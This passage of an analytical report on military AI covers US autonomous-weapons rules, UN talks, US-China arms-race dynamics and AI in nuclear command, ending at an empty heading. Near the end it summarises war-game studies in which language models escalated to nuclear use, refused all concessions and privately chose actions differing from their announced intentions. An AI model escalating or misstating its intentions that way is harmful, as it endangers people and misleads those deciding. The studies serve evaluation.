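Trump's order directed the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to adapt commercial and open-source AI for military use, according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego (2026). Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, feared that the Pentagon would shorten testing. He asked how a new version would prevent friendly fire, whether officials had told allies about autonomous weapons passing through their territory, and what capacity the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had to reduce civilian harm.

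Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it fields. This is persuasive for faults that lose battles, since no commander wants a drone that misses tanks or attacks its own side, but less so for a drone that hits every tank and sometimes a civilian bus, because the commander may never learn of the mistake.

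A yearly review would suit the technology better than the current ten-year limit. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that innovation can make a policy outdated within six months. But a yearly review would also give defence secretaries more chances to remove safeguards they find inconvenient.

### The Senate and House drafts

Congress could prevent that by putting the safeguards into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed to do so in its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence authorisation act, which it finished on 10 June. The proposal came largely from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

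According to Arms Control Today, the draft would require that operators be able to supervise a system, receive enough data to monitor it, and intervene or end its operation. Fail-safe mechanisms would have to allow manual control, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The draft would also write the Directive's review process into law and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

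The draft also borrows substantially from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes his aim as keeping authority over lethal force with humans. But apart from a ban on AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons, the draft largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Like the Directive, it doesn't spell out what human judgement would look like.

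The records and the repository may be its most useful parts. After the strike on the school in Minab, reporters had to rely on unnamed officials to learn whether Maven had recommended the site. A record of why the software ranked it as a target could have shown this within days. Near misses matter because deadly accidents are rare, and a mistaken launch reveals the same fault whether or not the crew aborts it.

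The requirement that an attack can be ended would be harder to meet, because a drone whose link is jammed cannot receive an order to stop. A timer that disarms the drone or a boundary it cannot cross might satisfy the law, depending on how the Pentagon interpreted "termination". If the law required a live link, it would rule out many of the drones the Pentagon wants to buy.

The House Armed Services Committee approved a much shorter version on 5 June. It would require the Pentagon to update its own policy and consider many of the same issues, but it is less specific and leaves more to officials, which would let the rules change as quickly as the weapons do. It would add little in practice, because Trump ordered an update the same day. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include robust safeguards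 in the final act.

The House committee released that final version on the evening of 8 December (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). The bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), has sections on autonomous defences against small drones, "operational autonomy requirements" for uncrewed ships, and a repository and regional hubs for weapons testing. No heading in its procurement and research titles mentions human judgement, Directive 3000.09 or an incident repository. Negotiators may still have kept the Senate's safeguards, because Congress often places policy rules in later titles.

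### How a testing budget can weaken a rule

The Senate draft would give much of the work to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The office would have to ensure that autonomous systems perform as expected against enemies who adapt. But the Pentagon's fiscal 2027 request would cut the office's budget by two-thirds, according to Arms Control Today. In 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already ordered it to cut about half its staff.

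Cutting a testing budget can weaken a rule even if its wording stays the same. If a drone never picks the wrong target in 3,000 realistic trials, testers can be about 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below 1 in 1,000. With a third of the money, they might run only 1,000 trials, and a perfect result would then give them the same confidence only that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000. For an army that launches 100,000 of these drones, the highest number of wrong targets consistent with the tests would rise from about 100 to about 300.

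The Directive requires "sufficient confidence" but sets no numerical threshold, so officials could decide for themselves which test results are sufficient. They could also test fewer weapons, use easier conditions or skip retesting after a software update. When drone designs change as often as they do in Ukraine, a test result can go out of date before an understaffed office finishes its report.

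An independent tester is most useful when the people running the tests have a conflict of interest. The military services have one because they want the weapons they are testing, and the Pentagon's drone manager has a similar conflict. There is still a case for a smaller office. The services run their own tests, and an extra layer of checking can delay equipment that soldiers need. Simulation can also replace some expensive field trials, if the simulated enemy behaves like the real one. The cut is only a request, and Congress can refuse it.

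### Whether people check the machine

Testing may show that a weapon errs once in 1,000 attacks, but not that the operator will notice the error. People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) reports an influential experiment in which Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave volunteers a simulated flying task. Some had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect, and they missed more of the events that it failed to flag than volunteers who had no aid. They also followed its wrong advice when other instruments, which were always correct, contradicted it. In targeting, an operator who made the first kind of error would miss a launcher that the software had not marked, and one who made the second would approve a strike on a school that it had mislabelled.

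Horowitz and Lauren Kahn looked for the same effect in a military setting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults across nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to judge whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, received advice attributed either to an AI system or to a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers also varied how thoroughly they said the adviser had been tested or trained.

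People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew the most. Trust also depended on how hard the task was, how confident people were in themselves and how the adviser was described.

This is worrying for software like Maven, since few of its many users can be experts in how it fails. The results suggest that familiarity with AI is a poor substitute for practice at catching its mistakes. But they don't prove that a short training course would make soldiers more likely to trust AI when it is wrong, because the study did not assign knowledge at random. The participants were also members of the public, and no lives depended on their answers.

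Automation bias is easy to confuse with a lack of time. An officer who has 20 seconds per name may distrust the software and still be unable to check its output. Training could help with bias, but only more reviewers or fewer targets would give that officer more time.

People make serious mistakes without any machine to mislead them. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, and his snipers and machine-gun team both reported movement. He authorised them to fire, but they hit the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded.

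Ramos thinks that software that compared the reports and flagged contradictions might have prevented the mistake. He still wants a person to make the final decision in close ground combat, where a child crouching by a road might be playing, injured or planting a bomb. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to confuse them. His distinction between places is more useful than a single rule for all weapons. His case shows the limits of human judgement, because every source he had agreed and he had no obvious reason to doubt them.

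### The UN talks

The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. The members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

On 4 September 2026 a group of government experts adopted a report by consensus after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon and sets out measures on risk and accountability. It also calls for "control" and "human judgment", terms that the Pentagon and its critics had been arguing over. The American delegate praised this wording at a preparatory meeting the following week, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Panama's delegate regretted that the report lacked guidance on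 how to apply judgement and control in practice, and Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

The full conference met in Geneva in November and ran past 4 a.m. on the 21st. Beforehand, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a set of rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, as Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports.

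The members agreed to "elaborate" an international instrument over the next two years and left open whether it would be binding. Julien Thoni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, said that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" (The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026)). He expects the work to separate weapons that humanitarian law already forbids from those that states could regulate.

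Supporters of binding rules argue that the technology is spreading faster than the talks are progressing. Austria's delegate warned in September that without a common rule each country would interpret the law in its own way, and that another round of discussion would not settle the remaining disputes. South Africa's delegate also wanted a mandate to negotiate, after more than a decade of deliberation.

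Russia's delegate argued that humanitarian law already covers weapons with AI, and saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. Israel has made similar arguments about existing law in earlier rounds. The delegate added that these weapons could reduce harm, but Russia offered no evidence of this at the meeting. The delegate also said that each state should decide how to keep the weapons under human control, but a common standard would be nearly meaningless if every state defined control for itself.

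The American position in September was less absolute. Its delegate wanted a mandate of several years, with more meetings and specialist subgroups, to work out how existing law applies and when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. The second question is difficult because a drone whose software changes every few weeks may no longer be the weapon that lawyers approved. But the United States has long preferred voluntary commitments, and ABC News reports that it and Russia want more freedom to develop such weapons. India took a middle position, asking for more time and warning against stigmatising a new technology when countries face different threats.

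The roughly 100 supporters could negotiate a treaty in another forum, without the objectors. Countries did this with landmines in 1997, after talks under the same Convention had produced only partial limits. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban. Russia's delegate called such a move counterproductive, and South Africa's warned that it would deepen divisions. If the talks stay under the Convention, any one of the three opponents could still block a binding text in 2028.

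## Whether one state's spending drives another's

American officials justify much of their drone spending by pointing to China, and Chinese military writers likewise point to the United States. If each country buys weapons because the other does, restraint by one could slow buying by both, but if each would buy the same weapons anyway, a country that held back would have fewer of them without slowing the other.

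### Races and things that resemble them

In an arms race, two states build up their forces unusually fast, each because the other is doing so. Budgets can rise on both sides without an arms race. Two armies that both order drones after watching the war in Ukraine are modernising in parallel, and each might have ordered them even if the other had bought nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic are commercial rivals that compete for customers and investors, and they would carry on competing if every army stopped buying AI. News stories about "the AI race" often mix together arms races, parallel modernisation and commercial rivalry.

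Whether one state's spending drives another's depends on how much the second state would have bought if the first had bought less. Nobody can observe that directly, but if planners are racing a rival, they will probably cite its weapons and order equipment suited to defeating them.

A state can start an arms race without wanting one. Weapons it buys for defence may look to a neighbour like preparation for an attack, so the neighbour buys more weapons too, and both end up poorer and no safer. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. It is worst when the same weapon can be used for both defence and attack. A minefield cannot be used to invade, but a drone that can sink a landing ship can also sink a warship in its home port.

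In August 2023, American commanders in the Pacific began to describe a future battle in the Taiwan Strait as a "Hellscape", and the Pentagon announced Replicator, its plan to field thousands of cheap drones. Americans regard these plans as defensive, since they matter only if China attacks. Easton (2026) found in *Crossing a Hellscape* that some Chinese observers see them as a ploy to wear down China's resolve and keep it reacting. China's defence ministry mocked the idea, but many Chinese military experts took it seriously and proposed better electronic warfare, attacks on American supply lines and laser weapons to protect ships, which are also defensive unless the ships are carrying an invasion force.

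The security dilemma doesn't fit Taiwan perfectly, because it assumes that both sides mainly want to be safe. China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force. If its leaders have decided to invade, American drones obstruct their plan, and reassuring them about American intentions would do little to reduce their weapons purchases.

### A model of a race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed in *Racing to the precipice* (2016) how a race can push people who fear a disaster into risking one. In their model, teams compete to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model. Each team has a capability, which is how fast it could go without precautions, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's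 safety level is the chance of avoiding disaster, so a level of 0.3 leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

The outcome also depends on enmity, or how much a team minds losing. Enmity ranges from 0, where a rival's safe victory is as good for the team as its own, to 1, where it is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.7 and team B has 0.4, both know this, and enmity is 1. If A chooses a safety level of 0.5, its score falls to 0.2. B can then win by choosing 0.15, and it will do so because a 15 per cent chance of a good outcome is better than none. To prevent this, A has to cut its safety to 0.3, the size of its lead, and so wins with a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

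If enmity is only 0.5, A can raise its safety to 0.6. B could still win by lowering its own safety to just below 0.3, but it would gain nothing, because it values A's victory at half of 0.6, which is also 0.3. The chance of disaster falls to 40 per cent. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Disaster is therefore most likely when the rivals are evenly matched and enmity is high.

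Armstrong and his co-authors also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and their rivals' capabilities. In one case, two teams have an enmity of 1, and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If neither team knows either capability, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If both teams know both capabilities, the winner's safety level is only as high as its lead, which averages one-third, so the chance of disaster rises to about 67 per cent. Teams that discover they are nearly level drop almost all caution, and close races are more common than one-sided ones.

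That result depends on each team choosing only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any time while safety research gradually raises the safe level of capability. The leader may go past that level and then pause until safety research or its rival catches up. When the danger is moderate, endless racing and this kind of pacing are both stable, because neither firm gains by changing course alone. Which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain in a model of this type. Knowing a rival's progress can therefore help if the two sides can slow down in response to each other.

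People seem to behave roughly as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were losing chose unsafe development more often and also reacted to what their opponent had just done. But players in an experiment risk far less than governments do.

Weapons buying differs from the 2016 model in several ways. An army with the second-best drones can still use them, and it can copy the leader's. Armies also buy every year, so they can respond to each other. A rushed weapon usually endangers its own side or nearby civilians first, as Patriot did in 2003, so an army has a selfish reason to test it. And no single actor decides, since Congress can refuse what the Pentagon says it needs to keep up with China. The pressure to skip tests when a rival seems close is probably the part of the model that applies best.

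### What China's military buys

The best public evidence on Chinese military AI comes from purchasing notices. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected the notices that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024.

Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, drew on more than 9,000 PLA requests for AI-related products and concentrated on those for command, sensors and targeting. They found repeated requests for software to detect ships and submarines, track satellites, combine data from different sensors and recommend decisions. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles, and another was for a library of material, in at least ten languages, for making deepfakes. None of the requests was for a major weapon system. Most of the budgets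 were small, and suppliers often had only three to six months to deliver, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting.

Probasco and colleagues conclude that the PLA wants AI that would counter American advantages, especially at sea and in space. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* had already found in 2021 that PLA units and laboratories were working on underwater drones and surveillance because the United States was traditionally stronger in those areas. But the PLA also hopes decision software will compensate for officers whose judgement it doubts, a problem it would have whatever the Pentagon bought.

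In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) examined 2,857 notices of contracts the PLA had awarded. State-owned companies and research institutes with long-standing military ties still held 11 of the top 15 places among suppliers. But of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, and two-thirds of those companies were founded after 2010. The PLA also buys well-known civilian products. CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* mentions procurement documents for DJI drones and Unitree robot dogs. A Reuters investigation carried by the Taipei Times (2025) found a dozen PLA tenders that year involving models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen.

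The 2,090 notices that give a contract value total $535.5 million, a surprisingly small average of about $256,000 each. Growth was steady but not rapid. There were 1,249 notices between May and December 2024, up 20 per cent from 1,039 in the same months of 2023 (McFaul and colleagues give 16 per cent, probably an arithmetic error), and their value rose by 12.5 per cent.

These figures are a poor measure of China's total military AI spending because they exclude classified contracts and any public notices the researchers missed. They also include some purchases that few people would call AI weapons, such as virtual-reality equipment. The requests show what the PLA wanted but not whether it received anything that works.

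### Whether the plans cite each other

Chinese researchers have responded to American work on drone swarms for years. *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (Ditter, 2025) describes a 2021 article in the journal of China's National University of Defense Technology that called for faster work on swarms because American progress posed a "realistic threat". Chinese researchers also use American research directly. One group concluded that swarms could attack warships, citing simulations by the US Naval Postgraduate School in which eight drones attacked a destroyer with Aegis defences and an average of 2.8 got through.

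On the American side, Hicks, who launched Replicator, and her speechwriter Aaron Sherman write in *Move Fast and Scale* that the need to deter China made the initiative urgent. Their account also shows a strong domestic motive. Hicks's team wanted a project that would force the Pentagon to fix its slow purchasing, and first presented the idea as a "Trojan Horse". When an adviser suggested concentrating on one type of equipment, nobody had yet settled on drones. Deterring China was a real reason for Replicator, but it was also the argument most likely to persuade the armed services and Congress to change how they buy.

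China was working on drone swarms before the United States announced Replicator, so the timing doesn't suggest that Replicator provoked that work. The Institute for the Study of War's *Lessons-learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) dates the first PLA-linked patent application for swarming to 2009. A Chinese state company tested a launcher for 48 drones by 2020 and one for up to 200 in 2021, two years before Hicks announced Replicator. Analysts quoted in Lau's *Is US replicating what China’s been doing for a decade* thought at the time that the United States was doing something similar to what China had done for ten years.

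The United States and China have influenced each other, but with long delays. China's larger drones resemble the American Reaper, and Chinese military writers often cite American operations as models. The American Replicator programme was in turn meant to offset China's advantage in numbers, and Chinese experts have since proposed ways to defeat it.

Battlefield lessons from Ukraine do not appear to determine what China buys. Cheap, pilot-flown drones dominate the fighting there, but ISW finds that the PLA has kept its earlier preference for AI-controlled swarms and large, sophisticated drones. An article in *PLA Daily*, the army's official newspaper, argued in March 2026 that the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East point towards swarms, although neither war has seen them used widely. ISW blames institutional inertia and Xi Jinping's purges, which make it risky for officers to question established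 policy. Wuthnow's *Rightsizing Chinese Military Lessons from Ukraine* similarly finds that many of the supposed lessons confirm strategies the PLA had been considering for years.

Chinese practice varies. Reuters reported that China had converted more than 200 old J-6 fighters into one-way attack drones, which looks more like the cheap mass attacks of recent wars. ISW also acknowledges that the Chinese approach may prove better.

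The United States seems to have learned more directly from other countries' wars. Its LUCAS attack drone follows the design of Iran's Shahed, and Amber Wang reported in the South China Morning Post that analysts believed Replicator built on lessons from Ukraine.

The evidence of a race between the United States and China is much stronger for what each country buys than for how much it spends. China would have little use for software that finds American submarines if the United States had none. But nobody has shown that a particular increase in one country's budget caused an increase in the other's. One Chinese financial report, for example, predicted that the country's market for military drones would exceed 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) a year by the end of the 2021–25 plan. The forecast assumed that China spends about the same share of its defence budget on drones as the United States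 does, so it isn't evidence that China is matching American spending.

### Deterrence and its price

Supporters of higher spending mainly argue that it deters war. If China's leaders expect thousands of drones to sink their landing ships, they may decide not to invade Taiwan, and the drones will have saved lives without being used. On this view, a US cut is dangerous even if it slows Chinese purchases, because China is close to Taiwan and the United States is far away.

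They also fear falling behind an adversary with fewer scruples. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, argues in *China's War Wolves* (2026) that an army willing to lose machines to gain time may keep advancing under fire, because it can bear those losses more easily than the loss of soldiers. The think tank wants the US government to constrain China's robotics programmes and look for weaknesses in the robots.

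Some Chinese military writers suggest that falling behind in drone numbers is especially dangerous. *Achieving Victory Through Quantity* (McCauley, 2026) describes a *PLA Daily* article that applies Lanchester's square law, under which a force's strength grows with the square of its size. If 200 drones fight 100 identical ones, the larger force has four times the strength and destroys all 100 while losing only about 27. Two governments that believed this would each have a strong reason to outbuy the other. But the law assumes that every drone can find and attack the enemy's drones. In Ukraine, most attack drones target vehicles and soldiers rather than other drones, and jamming stops many of them.

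Another argument for fielding autonomous weapons early is that it gives a country more influence over the norms for using them. The country can show others how to test and supervise the weapons, and it has something to offer in negotiations over limits. This is plausible, but it works only if the country behaves well. American influence over testing standards will suffer if the planned cuts to the Pentagon's testing office go ahead.

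The deterrence argument is strong where a specific weapon would defeat a specific attack, as with drones against landing ships. It is weaker as a reason to match a rival's total spending, since an effective defence may cost much less than the force it stops. The claim about scruples also needs qualifying, because *Harnessed Lightning* found that some Chinese officers had serious reservations about lethal autonomous weapons, although military laboratories were working on target recognition and automatic fire control.

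### Restraint and how to check it

The most developed arguments for restraint concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most mental work as well as people. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use a simple model in which an actor is safe as long as its AI's capability stays below the level it knows how to control. When capability is about to pass that level, the actor has to wait. A race makes waiting harder and leaves less time for safety research at each stage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing would make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research and would encourage secrecy.

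If a rival fields a new drone every few months, testers have only a few months to examine the weapon built to counter it. Restraint on both sides could give them more time and save money. If both countries double their drone forces and neither gains an advantage, they have spent more and made any war between them more destructive.

Critics reply that nobody could check whether a rival was keeping its promises. Inspectors can count missiles or measure a warship, but a drone's autonomy is in its software. Ditter notes that the same drone hardware can be programmed for many tasks. Suppose two countries agreed that a person must select every target. An inspector might examine a drone and find only terminal guidance, but a software update the next day could let it choose targets on its own. Few armies would show a rival the code, because it would reveal how to fool the weapon.

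This is a serious objection to a ban on software, but a weaker one to other limits. Satellites can watch large test ranges and factories, and investigators can examine wreckage, as they did in Zaporizhzhia. States can also keep to some rules without inspection because a state that broke them would hurt itself. For instance, an army gains little from a drone that attacks its own troops, and two rivals could share methods for preventing this without trusting each other much.

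Probasco and colleagues think binding commitments between the United States and China are unlikely, but they still recommend talks on decision-support software. These talks could produce minimum technical standards and reduce the risk that one side misreads the other. This aim seems realistic, since the UN talks have not settled even the legal status of a future instrument.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

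*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a way to restrain the most dangerous AI projects without a treaty. It concerns AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt finances the company that makes the Hornet drone, and Wang is now Meta's AI chief.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a state that built superintelligent AI could dominate its rivals if it kept control of the system, and endanger everybody if it lost control. Either outcome would threaten other powers' survival, so they would act before it happened. They could secretly corrupt a training run or, at the extreme, destroy the data centre. If every government knows this, none will make an open bid for superintelligence. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured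 destruction, which is supposed to deter nuclear war.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that MAIM requires each side to see what the other is doing. A government might miss a real breakthrough, or mistake ordinary work for a threat and attack it. Suppose, with invented figures, that spies watch 1,000 projects, of which 20 are real bids for superintelligence, and that they flag 90 per cent of the real bids and 5 per cent of the rest. That gives 18 correct warnings and 49 false ones, so nearly three-quarters would be mistaken.

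Sabotage might also achieve too little. Wildeford doubts the whole scheme in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. Destroying a data centre does not destroy copies of a model kept elsewhere or its engineers' knowledge, so an attack might delay a project by only months. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the arrangement becomes unstable if states learn to protect their projects from covert sabotage. A worried rival would then have to choose between doing nothing and attacking openly.

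*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that capable states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it, and that the right measures could make those threats stabilising. A frightened government probably would consider sabotage, but its threats would not necessarily be stabilising. Nuclear deterrence works partly because a launch is hard to mistake for anything else, while the last stage of a dangerous training run may look much like the stage before it.

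MAIM would do little to limit drones, because hundreds of companies make them and no single factory matters enough to justify an attack on another power's territory. Large data centres are few, expensive and easy to find, but an analyst could not tell from satellite images whether one was training a superintelligence or running office software.

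## How military AI could contribute to nuclear war

None of the autonomous weapons described so far carries a nuclear warhead, and no government says it lets AI decide whether to launch one. AI could still contribute to a nuclear war by giving a false warning of attack, giving a leader bad advice, starting or widening a conventional fight, or making a country fear that an enemy can find its hidden missiles. A person would probably still give the order, so the risk depends largely on what that person believes and how long they have to check it.

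### AI in nuclear command and control today

Nuclear command and control consists of the sensors, communications, people and procedures through which a country orders or withholds the use of nuclear weapons. Governments keep most of the details secret.

In the United States, only the president can order a nuclear strike. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) notes that the satellites and radars that warn of missile launches already use semi-automated technology to detect and track them. The United States is now modernising its command network. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI would help staff handle data but must never make the decision. There is no public evidence that a general-purpose model has any part in launch procedures.

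Russia has the best-known automated system, Perimeter, which the Soviet Union put into service in 1985. By most accounts, officers would switch it on during a crisis. It would then monitor for signs of nuclear explosions, such as tremors and radiation, and check whether the links to the military leadership still worked. If it detected explosions and the links were dead, Perimeter would pass launch authority to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could fire command rockets, which would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

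Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on Perimeter, said that Soviet leaders had considered a fully automatic version and rejected it, though some accounts say that the system can launch without the crew. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter was still on duty. Its present condition is unclear, and no public evidence supports claims that Russia has added AI to it. The design does not need AI, because a few fixed rules are enough.

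Even less is publicly known about China, which long kept most of its warheads separate from their missiles. The Pentagon says China is now building the satellites, radars and silos it would need to launch its missiles before incoming warheads land. The Chinese army has also asked suppliers for software that recommends decisions, but no public evidence connects that software with nuclear launches.

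### False warnings

A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a nearby submarine could take less than 15. Once officers have detected the launch, checked it and reached the president, only a few minutes may remain to fire American land-based missiles before the incoming warheads destroy them.

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He expected a real attack to involve far more missiles, ground radar showed nothing, and he did not trust the new system. The system had registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket flames.

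Modern image-recognition software might have distinguished the clouds from the rockets. But developers cannot train it on data from a real nuclear missile attack, because there has never been one. They have to use simulations and test launches, which may not include unusual glare or an enemy's attempt to deceive the software.

A more accurate warning system can be more dangerous if people stop doubting it. Suppose a country gets ten false alarms a decade and its leaders have a 1 in 1,000 chance of acting on each. The chance of a mistaken launch is about 1 per cent a decade. If AI cut false alarms to one a decade, but leaders had a 1 in 50 chance of acting on it, the risk would double to 2 per cent. If their chance of acting rose only to 1 in 200, the risk would halve to 0.5 per cent. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

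The main safeguard against a false warning of attack is to check one kind of sensor against another. In November 1979, American screens showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had entered the warning computers. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack. AI could weaken this safeguard if a single program merged satellite and radar data into one estimate, because a fault in the program could then look like agreement between the sensors. Patriot missile crews in 2003 likewise saw little more than the computer's conclusions.

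### Advice to leaders

A language model could summarise intelligence for a leader, predict an enemy's response and draft a list of options. A summary that left out an offer to negotiate could do as much harm as a false alarm.

In the early 1980s, the KGB used a computer model to compare Soviet power with American power, which was set at 100. The model weighed about 40,000 pieces of military, political and economic data. Soviet analysts thought a score below 40 would leave their country dangerously inferior and might tempt the United States to strike first. By 1984 the score was about 45, according to a 1990 American intelligence review. Moscow had also ordered its agents abroad to report possible signs of war preparations, and some sent reports they did not believe themselves, so the model's score partly reflected its users' fears.

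In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, several of President Kennedy's advisers at first wanted to bomb the Soviet missile sites. Kennedy had 13 days and advisers who argued, and he chose a naval blockade instead. Bad advice from AI could cause a war only if this kind of argument failed, which could happen if a leader had only minutes to decide, or if all the advisers had used the same model and repeated the same mistake.

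### Nuclear crises played by language models

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) used war games to test what language models would do in a crisis. They put one model at a time in charge of eight fictional countries, using GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a "base" version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. Each model played ten games of 14 turns in each of three scenarios. The researchers scored every action for escalation, giving 60 points to a nuclear attack and 28 to other serious violence.

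All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The base version was the most violent. These models are now obsolete, and the results also depended on the instructions. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two simple, non-technical changes greatly reduced escalation in a later version of the same game.

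*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared GPT models with more than 200 national security experts in a two-move game about a US-China crisis. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness depended on the version and on whether the researchers asked for a team's decision directly or had the model simulate the team's discussion first. In the simulated discussions, the players hardly responded to each other, and their backgrounds made little difference. One model simulating several advisers is therefore a poor substitute for advisers who really disagree.

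In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set up much longer games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Twelve of the games had a deadline. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. To simulate accidents, the program sometimes replaced the chosen action with a more extreme one without telling the opponent.

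The 30 available actions ran from complete surrender, which scored −95, to full strategic nuclear war, which scored 1,000. The models received a description of each action but not its score. The table shows how often each model reached each of three levels in its 14 appearances, counting both sides when it played itself.

| Model | 450 or more (tactical nuclear use) | 850 or more (threat of strategic attack) | 1,000 (full nuclear war) |
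|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. That figure may be too high, because it seems to count every action that scored 450 or more, and a model could score 850 by threatening a strategic attack without having used any nuclear weapon. It is clearer that the models made no concessions, since none of them chose any of the eight actions that conceded something, even when losing.

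Of the models, GPT-5.2 changed most under time pressure. In games without a deadline, its highest escalation score was typically 175, for nuclear posturing, and it lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, its highest score was typically 900, and it won three-quarters of its games. Only Gemini chose full nuclear war deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a simulated accident escalated an already extreme choice.

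Payne describes the scenarios as deliberately artificial. Every game had a winner, even if it ended in full nuclear war, so the rules could reward a move that would in reality ruin both countries. Some instructions encouraged boldness, such as by telling a player that its opportunity might not come again. No people played the same games for comparison, and 21 games are too few to establish how often rare events happen. Claude never reached full nuclear war in its 14 appearances, but that would be consistent with a true rate as high as 19 per cent. Newer models have since replaced all three models tested.

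A game without real stakes can show that a model is capable of recommending a nuclear strike and that its advice can change with how the problem is described, but not how often this would happen in a real crisis or whether a leader would take the advice. The effect of deadlines is probably the most useful finding, because real crises also have deadlines. A military that tested a model only in games without deadlines could wrongly conclude that the model was cautious.

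### Clashes between automated forces

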